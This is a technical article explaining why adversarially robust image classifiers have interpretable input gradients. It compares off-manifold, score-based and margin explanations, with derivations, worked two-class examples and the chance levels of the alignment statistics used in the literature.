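# Measuring the alignment of classifier gradients with data manifolds and score estimates

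## Input gradients, robust classifiers and three explanations to test

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "dog" or "ship". Its input gradient measures how fast its output changes as each pixel changes. The gradient has one number per pixel, so it can be viewed as an image too. For an ordinary network, this image looks like static. For a network trained to withstand deliberate tampering with its input, it looks like a rough drawing of the object. Researchers have known this since about 2017 and have proposed several explanations. Depending on the explanation, the gradient should point along the surface near which natural images lie, towards more probable images of the class, or towards the image itself. Measuring gradient alignment means computing how closely the gradient follows one of these directions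 and comparing the result across networks.

### Gradients and robust training

Let x be an image, written as a list of d pixel values. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072. The network's last layer returns one real number per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. These numbers are the logits, and the largest of them determines the predicted class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

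p(y = i | x) = exp fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the cross-entropy loss L, which is −log p(y | x) for the correct label y, averaged over the training images.

"Input gradient" usually means the logit gradient ∇fᵢ(x), the direction in pixel space in which the logit of class i rises fastest, although several of the early studies plotted the gradient of the loss instead. The two behave differently because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit shifts every logit gradient by ∇g(x) but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that one can therefore make a logit gradient look like anything without changing any prediction.

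An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Ideally the attacker's permitted changes would be all those that leave a human observer's answer the same. Nobody can define that set, as Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, point out, and so researchers use a ball instead: every change δ whose size is at most a radius ε. Size means either ordinary Euclidean length (ℓ₂) or the largest change to any one pixel value (ℓ∞). The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes a small step that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left it, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack throughout training and fits the network to the altered images:

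min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training performs the outer minimization. A larger ε makes the classifier more robust but generally less accurate on unaltered images.

Randomized smoothing is another way to make a classifier robust. It replaces the network's output at x with the average output over many copies of x, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added. The averaged classifier's prediction provably stays constant within a computable distance of x.

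Gradient-norm regularization penalizes a network's sensitivity to its input by adding λ‖∇L‖² to the loss. Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation". *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) revived it as a defence against adversarial attacks.

### How the phenomenon came to light

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that, in networks trained on handwritten digits and house numbers, their penalty also made the gradients easier to interpret as reasons for a prediction. Attacks on these networks meant to turn a 0 into another digit often produced an image resembling that digit, and people rated the resulting mistakes as more legitimate.

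Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew wide attention to the effect in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They plotted loss gradients for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would pick out, while those of standard networks had no coherent pattern. The training radii were small, such as 0.314 in ℓ₂ for CIFAR-10 with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then ran PGD with a radius far larger than the one used in training. With a standard network, this produced a noisy copy of the original image, but with a robust network, the result could often pass for a member of another class. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the ball of permitted changes captures a little of how human vision works, since people also ignore changes that small, but they called their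 experiments exploratory.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the large-radius attack to generate images. They fitted a Gaussian to the training images of a class, drew a blurry seed from it, and ran PGD on the seed to raise the class score. With minor changes, the same procedure filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution photographs and turned sketches into animals. The ImageNet classifier they used was only 45% accurate. Their samples reached an Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier recognises the images confidently, of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and where lower is better, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues plausibly attributed this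 discrepancy to their samples being in effect adversarial examples, which tend to carry over to other classifiers, including the one used to compute the Inception Score.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether these results were specific to adversarial training by repeating the experiments with randomized smoothing. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise and smoothed it with σ = 0.5. Starting from a photograph, they searched within an ℓ₂ distance of 40 for an image that scored highly for a chosen class, averaging the logit gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images took on features of the chosen class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network, while an ordinary network produced only grain. Among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, small values scattered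 fragments of the target class over the picture, and large ones tended to produce a single object. The images still often lacked global coherence. One synthesised solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes.

Kaur and colleagues took this as support for the idea that robust classifiers in general show the effect, but said that its root cause remained unclear. Their main comparison changed two things at once, since the smoothed network was trained with noise and its gradients were averaged. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) later found in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that training with noise alone produces some of the effect. Classifiers trained with strong noise, but without adversarial examples, generated recognisable cars, birds and ships. With weak noise the shapes were hard to make out, although accuracy on clean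 images was almost the same.

The effect also appears in more than one network design. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares several architectures and reports that one can tell a robust model from a vulnerable one just by looking at its gradients on clean images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) puts the effect to practical use by training a classifier adversarially so that its gradients can steer an image generator towards a class.

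### One name for three observations

Kaur and colleagues coined the term "perceptually aligned gradients", which soon came to refer to more than one thing. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguished three observations that the term had been used for.

- **Relevance.** At a natural image, the gradient of a robust model highlights the pixels that matter for the class and passes over the rest. Tsipras and colleagues saw this in their gradient plots.
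- **Generation.** Following the gradient for many steps produces an image of the class. Kaur and colleagues used the term in this sense.
- **Sharper averaged maps.** Averaging the gradients of a network over noisy copies of an image, a technique called SmoothGrad, gives a cleaner map than the raw gradient.

SmoothGrad is connected to robustness through randomized smoothing. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, so a SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network is the input gradient of the smoothed network.

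Relevance and generation are easy to confuse. Relevance concerns a single gradient at a real photograph, while generation needs useful gradients at a blurry seed and at every intermediate image, most of which resemble nothing in the training set. A network could in principle have one property without the other. The literature does not use these concepts consistently. Srinivas and colleagues list Ganz and colleagues among those who mean relevance, but Ganz and colleagues check for the property by running a large-radius attack and inspecting the resulting images, which is a test of generation.

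### A sheet of paper in a room

Two of the three explanations rest on ideas from geometry and probability, which a physical analogy can illustrate. In this analogy, pixel space is a room, with d = 3 dimensions instead of thousands. The data manifold is a gently curved sheet of paper hanging in the room, with k = 2 dimensions, and each natural image is a grain of dust on the sheet. At any grain, two independent directions along the sheet span the tangent space, and the remaining direction leaves the sheet.

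For a real photograph, the tangent directions are changes that keep it looking like a photograph, such as a slight turn of the head or a shift in the light. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the tangent space this way, and argues that people struggle to interpret a gradient that points out of it because it describes a change towards an unnatural image. Random static points almost entirely out of the manifold, because few dimensions are tangent. In one of the paper's datasets, handwritten digits produced by a generative model, only 10 of 1,024 dimensions are.

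The score at a point, ∇ log p(x), points in the direction in which the log density of the data rises fastest. If the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, the score is undefined off it, so in practice researchers blur the distribution with a little noise. The score at a point off the manifold then points mostly back towards it. The class-conditional score, ∇ log p(x|y), is the same gradient for the density of a single class. The posterior gradient, ∇ log p(y|x), points in the direction in which the probability of class y rises fastest, whether or not the density of the data also rises.

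### The three accounts

On the off-manifold account, robust training removes a classifier's sensitivity to directions that leave the manifold, so the remaining gradient is tangent to it. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, gave an early version in terms of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. They conjectured that in a standard network this boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, so that a small step off the manifold crosses it, and that robust training removes the tilt. Srinivas and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of robust training. The usual robustness penalties treat all directions in pixel space alike, but the classification loss counteracts them only along the manifold, where the classifier needs some sensitivity to tell the classes apart. A robust model should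 therefore have a large tangent fraction, the share of the gradient's length that lies in the tangent space. Srinivas and colleagues also narrow the claim from the whole data manifold to the signal, the part of the image that carries information about the label (the bird, say, and not the branch it sits on). *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on this account to justify its choice of adversarially trained networks.

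The score account starts from Srinivas and Fleuret's observation that if one treats exp fᵢ(x) as an unnormalised probability density for images of class i, the softmax formula is Bayes' rule. With equally common classes, the logit gradient is then exactly the class-conditional score of a density model implicit in the classifier. This holds for any softmax classifier. The empirical hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful when the implicit density resembles the true one, and Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that fitting the density directly may have effects similar to those of adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues supplied a mechanism in which the negative logit is an energy, so low energy means high density. Adversarial examples are then high-energy points close to real images, and training on them lowers that energy, leaving the kind of flat, low-energy region around the data that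 a generative model needs. Under the score account, the similarity between the logit gradient and an independent estimate of ∇ log p(x|y) should be large. Researchers now obtain this estimate from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn a score in order to remove noise.

The margin explanation relies on the distance from an image to the decision boundary and needs neither a manifold nor a density. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) begin with a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin. The distance from an image to that boundary is the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. Since the length of the image is fixed, the distance can grow only if the gradient turns towards the image or directly away from it. The relation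 is only approximate for neural networks, but the hypothesis is still that features of the image reappear in the gradient as the distance grows, which makes the gradient readable to people. If so, the cosine between the gradient and the image itself should be large. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study a closely related property they call normal alignment, where the classifier's outputs at each training image vary only along the direction of that image. They prove that such a classifier is as robust as possible locally, under a condition that rules out constant functions, and they apply the idea to data too sparse to be usefully described by a manifold.

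### Why looking at the pictures does not settle it

All three accounts predict the dog-like gradient of a robust network, and the directions they name overlap. Multiplying every pixel of a photograph by 1.01 gives a slightly brighter photograph that still looks natural, so the direction of the image itself is roughly a tangent direction. A gradient that had turned towards the image because of the margin would therefore also have a high tangent fraction. The score can coincide with tangent directions too. Bordt and colleagues prove that when the data spread uniformly around a manifold, a classifier whose implicit density matches the true one has tangent gradients.

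Visible structure is also easy to produce. Bordt and colleagues note that anything projected onto the tangent space, even a random vector, looks structured, and that this structure need not relate to the classification decision. Kim and colleagues cite a warning from older work on explaining networks. Two popular methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, produced crisp maps that people took for explanations, until a later analysis showed that the methods were partly reconstructing the input image regardless of the network's decision.

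There is also no correct picture to compare a gradient with. Ganz and colleagues observe that countless changes would make an image look more like a given class, and they wrote in 2023 that no quantitative metric for the property existed. Judgement by eye therefore depends on the viewer and on how the gradient is displayed. Even Tsipras and colleagues, who otherwise left their gradients unprocessed, clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest. Such judgements can differ widely. Tsipras and colleagues wrote that the gradients of standard models appeared "very noisy", but two years later Srinivas and Fleuret set out to explain why they are "highly structured".

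## What the mathematics already settles

Some of the quantities that researchers compare are equal by definition or by Bayes' rule, so their agreement is not evidence for any account of robust gradients. Others can differ even for a perfect classifier, although they seem as if they should agree. A few short derivations distinguish the two cases.

### Off-manifold robustness and the tangent fraction

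Let f be a single output of a classifier and x an image on the data manifold. The matrix P projects vectors onto the tangent space at x, and Q = I − P projects them onto the normal space, the d − k directions perpendicular to the manifold. The gradient ∇f is the sum of P∇f and Q∇f. These are perpendicular, so ‖∇f‖² = ‖P∇f‖² + ‖Q∇f‖².

Now add Gaussian noise u with variance σ² in every pixel. If the noise is small, the output changes by about ∇f·u, and the average squared change is

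E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≈ σ²‖∇f‖²

The off-manifold part of the noise is Qu. On its own it changes the output by about ∇f·Qu, which equals Q∇f·u, so

E[(f(x + Qu) − f(x))²] ≈ σ²‖Q∇f‖²

Dividing the second line by the first gives the share of the output change that off-manifold noise causes:

share = ‖Q∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖² = 1 − (tangent fraction)²

The approximation becomes exact as σ goes to 0. Srinivas and colleagues state this result as a theorem that a model is robust off the manifold, relative to its overall sensitivity, if and only if its gradient is tangent. A tangent fraction of 0.6 means that off-manifold noise causes 64% of the squared change, regardless of the network or how it was trained. When the noise is very small, either quantity can be calculated from the other, so measuring both adds no information.

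The share also depends on the number of tangent and normal directions. For CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimate tangent spaces of 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 of the 3,072 directions normal. Off-manifold noise would then cause about 96% of the change even if the gradient pointed in a random direction. Their experiments instead use tangent and normal perturbations of equal length, which amounts to comparing ‖P∇f‖²/k with ‖Q∇f‖²/(d − k). These are equal when the tangent fraction is √(k/d), its chance level, here about 0.20. By this measure, a network can therefore be more robust to normal perturbations than to tangent ones even when most of its gradient is normal to the manifold.

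With noise of ordinary size, the equivalence can fail badly. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a sine wave of tiny amplitude and high frequency to a function hardly changes its values but can change its gradient enormously. For example, if the manifold is the x₁-axis of a plane and f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), the gradient at the origin is (1, 10), so 99% of its squared length is normal to the manifold. Yet if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions, its off-manifold part causes only about 0.5% of the squared change in f. Whether real networks have such ripples is an empirical question.

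### What training has to contribute

The equivalence holds for any differentiable function, trained or untrained. The off-manifold account includes the further claim that robust training lowers the off-manifold share. Srinivas and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say they have no rigorous theoretical explanation for it.

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w at every image. If all training images lie in a linear subspace, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is a weighted sum of training images. Without a penalty, gradient descent therefore leaves the part of w perpendicular to the subspace at its random starting value. The penalty λ‖w‖², which for this model is a gradient-norm penalty, shrinks that part to zero. Within the subspace, the classification loss counteracts the shrinking. The trained w is then a combination of training images, so a perturbation perpendicular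 to the subspace has no effect on the output.

In their argument for neural networks, Srinivas and colleagues split the penalty the same way, into λ‖P∇f‖² and λ‖Q∇f‖², and only the first term trades off against the classification loss. The argument assumes that training can reduce the normal part of the gradient without disturbing the tangent part. This is possible in a linear model, but in a deep network the same parameters affect both parts.

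High accuracy cannot replace robust training as a way to make a classifier's gradients tangent to the data manifold, and a large margin does not guarantee tangent gradients either. Bordt and colleagues prove this with data on a closed curve that runs along the edges of a cube in d dimensions. Half of the curve's length is parallel to the first axis and half is perpendicular to it, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. The two-layer network with the largest margin classifies every point correctly, and its gradient points along the first axis everywhere. The gradient is therefore exactly tangent to the curve at about half of the points and exactly normal to it at the rest.

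### The gradient of the best possible classifier

If the density p(x|j) of every class were known, Bayes' rule would give the best possible classifier. With equally common classes,

log p(i|x) = log p(x|i) − log Σⱼ p(x|j)

Differentiating the last term gives Σⱼ ∇p(x|j) / Σⱼ p(x|j). Since ∇p(x|j) = p(x|j) ∇log p(x|j), this is an average of the class scores, weighted by the probability of each class:

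∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

The posterior gradient is the class score minus the probability-weighted mean of all class scores. That mean equals ∇log p(x), the score of the data as a whole. Unequal class frequencies only add constants to the logarithms, so the formula still holds if the weights p(j|x) account for those frequencies.

The weights add up to one, so anything that all the class scores have in common drops out. Srinivas and colleagues use this to argue that the best classifier's gradient lies on what they call the signal manifold. They first say that class scores are tangent to the data manifold "by definition", because the class densities define the manifold. A linear combination of tangent vectors is tangent, so the posterior gradient is tangent as well. They then divide each image, pixel by pixel, into signal and distractor. If the distractor does not depend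 on the label, its contribution d(x) to the score is the same for every class, and the formula gives

d(x) − Σⱼ p(j|x) d(x) = 0

The gradient is therefore zero on the branch and can be non-zero only on the bird.

The cancellation is correct if d(x) is the same for every class, but their definition of a distractor does not guarantee this. It requires only that the distractor pixels, taken by themselves, be independent of the label. Suppose an image has two pixels, each bright or dark at random, and the label records whether they match. Either pixel alone is independent of the label, so the definition allows one of them to count as a distractor, yet the best classifier needs both. The cancellation requires that the distractor give no information about the label even once the signal is known. This is plausible for a bird on a branch if the branch gives no information about the species. Srinivas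 and colleagues note that with many diverse classes there may be no distractor, because backgrounds are informative too.

### Are class scores tangent?

The premise that class scores are tangent to the data manifold has a more serious problem. Srinivas and colleagues define the best classifier on data blurred with noise, and off the manifold the score of the blurred distribution points mostly back towards the manifold rather than along it.

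Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that at any point close to the manifold but not on it, the ratio of the tangent part of the score to its normal part goes to zero as the noise shrinks. Their simplest case is a line in a plane. The score at x is proportional to a weighted average of the arrows from x to the points on the line. As the noise shrinks, the weight concentrates on the nearest point, so the average arrow points straight back to the line. They use the result to estimate the manifold's dimension by collecting a trained diffusion model's scores at many noisy copies of one data point and counting the directions the scores hardly ever point in. For spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, the counts were 11 and 51.

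The size of the effect follows from an expansion by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*. Let π(x) be the point of the manifold nearest to x. For small noise of variance σ², the blurred log density is

log p_σ(x) ≈ −‖x − π(x)‖² / 2σ² + log p(π(x)) + H(x) + constant

where H depends on how the manifold curves. The distance term grows without limit as σ shrinks, while the term that contains the data density stays the same size. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*, prove a corresponding expansion for the score. Its leading term is −(x − π(x))/σ², which points from x straight back to the manifold.

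At a point on the manifold, the leading term vanishes, but the score can still have a normal part, which comes from H. For example, if the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius R, the blurred density is slightly higher just inside the circle than just outside it. For small noise, the score at a point on the circle points inwards with length 1/(2R) and has no tangent part.

So class scores are not tangent in general, but the conclusion that Srinivas and colleagues drew from the premise can survive. If all classes lie on the same manifold, they share the distance term and the curvature term, and both drop out of the posterior gradient:

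∇log p(i|x) ≈ ∇log p(π(x)|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(π(x)|j)

Every term on the right is tangent to the manifold at π(x). Bordt and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a simpler model of the density. They noticed that a term normal to the manifold and unrelated to the class could dominate the class score, and proposed that a classifier's gradient should match the gradient of log[p(x|i)/p(x)] instead. By Bayes' rule this function is log p(i|x) plus a constant, so its gradient is the gradient of the log posterior.

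In *TCFG*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in a real image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5. They collected 17,000 scores at each noise level, with and without a text prompt, and computed the main directions of each set. The strongest directions were similar in the two sets, and the weaker ones were less so. They interpret this to mean that the two kinds of score share their normal parts and differ in their tangent parts. The evidence is suggestive at best, because directions of nearly equal strength are poorly determined, and the weaker ones could fail to match for that reason alone.

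The cancellation also depends on the classes sharing a manifold. Suppose instead that two classes lie on parallel lines, x₂ = a and x₂ = −a, and are distributed identically along them. With noise of variance σ², the gradient of the log-odds is (0, 2a/σ²), which is perpendicular to both lines, so a perfect classifier would have a tangent fraction of zero. The mathematics does not determine whether dogs and ships are more like two parts of one surface or two separate surfaces.

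### A worked example with two classes

A small example shows the difference between class scores and classifier gradients. Two equally common classes lie along the first axis of a plane, with means +1 and −1 and variance 1 each. Adding noise of variance 0.01 in both directions gives each class a variance of 1.01 along the axis and 0.01 across it. The manifold is the first axis, so its tangent direction is (1, 0).

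The score of a Gaussian is the displacement from its mean, divided by the variance and reversed in sign. For the positive class this is

∇log p(x|+) = (−(x₁ − 1)/1.01, −x₂/0.01)

and for the negative class x₁ + 1 replaces x₁ − 1. Subtracting one from the other gives the gradient of the log-odds, log[p(+|x)/p(−|x)], which is (2/1.01, 0), or about (1.98, 0), at every point of the plane. The posterior gradient for the positive class is the same vector multiplied by p(−|x), so it has the same direction.

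| Point | Positive class score | Negative class score | Log-odds gradient | Cosine of positive score and log-odds gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (0.495, 0) | (−1.485, 0) | (1.98, 0) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | (0.495, −10) | (−1.485, −10) | (1.98, 0) | about 0.05 |
| (1.5, 0) | (−0.495, 0) | (−2.475, 0) | (1.98, 0) | −1 |

The point (0.5, 0.1) is one noise standard deviation from the axis, so it is an ordinary sample. Yet the normal part of the positive class score there is about 20 times the tangent part, and the cosine is close to zero. If the noise variance were 0.0001 and the point were still one standard deviation from the axis, the cosine would fall to about 0.005, although the classifier would hardly change.

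At (1.5, 0), the class score has no normal part and points in the opposite direction to the classifier's gradient. This point is beyond the mean of the positive class, so the density of that class increases to the left. The probability of the positive class still increases to the right, because the density of the negative class falls proportionally faster in that direction. Half of the positive samples lie beyond the mean, and for all of them the tangent part of the class score points in the opposite direction to the classifier's gradient.

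The classifier in this example is perfect and its log-odds gradient is fully tangent everywhere, yet its cosine with the class score ranges from −1 to 1. A low cosine with the score therefore does not show that a classifier is poor or that its gradient leaves the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues use the class score as a stand-in for the posterior gradient, reasoning that both lie on the same manifold. They acknowledge that the stand-in is only approximate.

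### The shift that softmax ignores

The example used the log-odds because the gradient of a single logit depends on more than the classifier's predictions. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes the gradient but no probability. In the two-class example, the logits f₊ = 0.99x₁ and f₋ = −0.99x₁ give the correct probabilities everywhere, and so do the two class log densities. At (0.5, 0.1), the gradient of f₊ is (0.99, 0) with the first choice and (0.495, −10) with the second, so the tangent fraction is 1 with the first and about 0.05 with the second.

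*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* demonstrates the same freedom on a full-sized network.

The 2023 paper alters VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, without changing its softmax outputs. The alteration badly distorts heatmaps computed from the logits but does not change those computed from the probabilities.

Cross-entropy does not directly favour one shift over another. With a linear last layer, the logits are fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·φ(x) + bᵢ, where φ(x) is the features that the earlier layers compute. For one training image, the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is (pᵢ − 1)φ(x) if i is the correct class and pᵢφ(x) otherwise. These derivatives add up to zero over all classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the wᵢ at its random starting value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. If the sum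 reaches zero, the logits add up to a constant and their gradients with respect to x add up to zero. In the example, by contrast, the class scores at (0.5, 0.1) add up to about (−0.99, −20). The same reasoning applies to adversarial training with cross-entropy, because the derivatives with respect to the wᵢ still add up to zero when the images change.

The gradient of the loss is free of the problem. For the correct class i it is

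∇L = −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

This is the posterior-gradient formula with the sign reversed and logits in place of log densities. The gradient of the difference between two logits is equally safe. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that loss gradients are close to zero when the network is confident and correct, so small irregularities left over from training can dominate them.

The shift matters to the off-manifold account only when the account is stated for logits rather than probabilities. Off-manifold noise can raise or lower all of a network's logits together with little or no effect on its probabilities. The score account always depends on the shift. Any classifier whose gradients match those of the best one has the right differences between its logit gradients, but for those gradients to equal the class scores, the part common to all of them must also be right.

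### Logits as a density model

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, give this common part a meaning. They too treat the negative logit as an energy, and they read the logits as a joint density of images and labels, p(x, i) = exp fᵢ(x)/Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability one. Summing over the labels gives a density of images alone:

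log p(x) = log Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x) − log Z

The first term on the right is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Its gradient is Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, the probability-weighted mean of the logit gradients, which on this reading is the score of the data as a whole. Adding g to every logit adds g to the log-sum-exp and leaves p(i|x) unchanged. Choosing g therefore amounts to choosing a density of images, and any density q(x) is compatible with any set of predictions. Setting g to log q(x) minus the original log-sum-exp produces q(x).

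In the example, the choice of logits determines whether the log-sum-exp matches the data density. With the class log densities as logits, it equals the true log density of the blurred data, up to a constant. With ±0.99x₁, it is log(2 cosh 0.99x₁), which does not depend on x₂ and so contains no information about the manifold. This function also grows without limit as |x₁| increases, so Z is infinite over the whole plane.

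A network can learn the density if it is trained to. Grathwohl and colleagues split log p(x, y) into log p(y|x), which they trained with cross-entropy, and log p(x), which they trained by raising the density of real images and lowering that of images sampled from the model. On CIFAR-10, their network was 92.9% accurate and could generate images of each class. A network of the same kind trained only to classify reached 93.6%. Ordinary training does not ensure that a network learns the density. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the implicit density of a standard network trained on CIFAR-100 was higher for noisy images than for real ones.

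Under the density reading, some apparent tests are also identities. The change in a logit between two images, fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x), is the log ratio of their implicit class densities. A popular test of explanation methods deletes pixels that a method rates as unimportant and records how much the output changes. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that when the output is a logit, this test measures the implicit density rather than the classifier's decision, and they recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead. Similarly, changing an image step by step to raise a logit moves it towards a peak of the implicit density, whether or not that density resembles the true one.

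## The statistics in use and their chance levels

A random direction aligns a little with any tangent space or reference vector, so a measured alignment means little without knowing the chance level. Researchers can calculate the chance level from the dimensions for some statistics but have to measure it for others, and their choice of what counts as random can then change the conclusion.

### The tangent fraction

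Bordt and colleagues project the gradient g onto the tangent space at the image and divide the length of the projection by the length of the gradient:

T = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖

To find the chance level, let g have d independent standard Gaussian entries, so that every direction is equally likely. Its squared length is d on average. Rotating the axes does not change the distribution of g, so we can choose axes such that k of them span the tangent space. The squared length of the projection is then k on average, and T is about √(k/d).

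The chance level is 0.10 for the 1,024-pixel digits with a 10-dimensional manifold and 0.22 for Bordt and colleagues' version of CIFAR-10, where k = 144 and d = 3,072. Values for single random directions have standard deviations of about 0.02 for the digits and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

The chance level depends heavily on k. If k equals d, every gradient has a tangent fraction of 1. For Bordt and colleagues' chest X-rays, d is 57,344, the number of pixels, and k is 7,168, the number of dimensions in the autoencoder that supplies the tangent spaces. The chance level is therefore 0.35, but the paper gives it as 0.20. A fraction of 0.30 would be above the paper's figure but below the correct chance level.

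*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those of a model's "perceptual manifold", the set of inputs that the model confidently assigns to a class. The alignment score is the average cosine of the angles between the subspaces spanned by these two sets of directions. It rises almost linearly as the comparison includes more of the model's directions, but so does the score of a random subspace. When the two subspaces have the same dimension, standard models score at chance and the most robust ones only slightly above it.

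### The off-manifold share

Srinivas and colleagues define gradient alignment through the off-manifold share, 1 − T², so lower values mean better alignment. Its chance level is 1 − k/d, or 99% for the digits and 95% for CIFAR-10 with k = 144.

The two statistics contain the same information but give different impressions. Bordt and colleagues measured a mean tangent fraction of 0.68 for an adversarially trained network on the digits. A gradient with that tangent fraction still has about 54% of its squared length outside the tangent space (1 − 0.68² ≈ 0.54). Because 0.68 is an average over images, the average off-manifold share is at most 54%. The off-manifold share falls below half only when the tangent fraction exceeds 0.71.

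The normal space has 1,014 dimensions here and the tangent space only 10, so the last column of the table divides the squared length per tangent direction by the squared length per normal direction.

| Tangent fraction | Off-manifold share | Tangent-to-normal ratio per direction (k = 10, d = 1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% | 1 |
| 0.30 | 91% | 10 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 34 |
| 0.68 | 54% | 87 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 432 |

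A gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.68 is therefore far from random and also far from tangent.

The off-manifold share for a set of images also depends on the averaging method. Suppose one image has a gradient of length 10 that is entirely normal to the manifold and another has a gradient of length 1 that is entirely tangent to it. The average of their off-manifold shares is 50%, but dividing the sum of the squared normal components by the sum of the squared gradient lengths gives 99%.

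### What people see in a tangent gradient

Bordt and colleagues ran a user study to test whether people can see the difference that the tangent fraction measures. Thirty students, most of them new to machine learning, compared pairs of images without knowing the hypothesis. They could choose image A, image B or "similar".

In the CIFAR-10 task, participants judged which of two heatmaps better highlighted the object. Heatmap A showed the gradient, and heatmap B showed Input × Gradient, which multiplies each gradient entry by its pixel value. In the two digit tasks, they judged which image was more structured, which the instructions illustrated with a field of random dots and a letter "A". The first digit task compared the normal and tangent parts of a heatmap. The second compared two randomly chosen heatmaps for the same digit, where heatmap B had the larger tangent fraction.

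| Task | Presentations | Chose A | Chose B | Remainder | Mean tangent fraction, A | Mean tangent fraction, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR 1 | 300 | 36 | 217 | 47 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| MNIST 1 | 600 | 0 | 580 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST 2 | 600 | 143 | 315 | 142 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

All three preferences for B were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The second digit task is the most informative, because the fractions differed by only 0.06 on average and students who expressed a preference still chose the higher one 69% of the time. The first digit task compares two extremes that no real gradient reaches. In the CIFAR-10 task, Input × Gradient copies some of the photograph into the heatmap, which could explain the preference without tangent spaces. The 300 presentations in that task also came from only 15 cases, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 300 independent judgements.

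The study supports the tangent fraction as a rough measure of visible structure. It did not compare standard networks with robust ones or test whether the structure was related to the classifier's decision. A random tangent vector also looks structured and has a tangent fraction of exactly 1, but it does not depend on the network's weights. Bordt and colleagues conclude that tangency can be necessary for a good explanation but is not sufficient.

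### Cosine similarity with a reference vector

When an account names a single direction r, such as the score or the image itself, the natural statistic is the cosine:

cos(g, r) = g·r / (‖g‖ ‖r‖)

The cosine between g and r is 1 if the vectors point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a random g, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10. This standard deviation is also the chance level of the tangent fraction with k = 1, because the absolute cosine is the fraction of g's length that lies along r. A cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 would be more than five standard deviations from chance, although r would account for only 1% of the gradient's squared length. Averaging absolute cosines changes the chance level from 0 to about 0.8/√d.

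If r is tangent, the absolute cosine can be no larger than the tangent fraction, but it can be much smaller.

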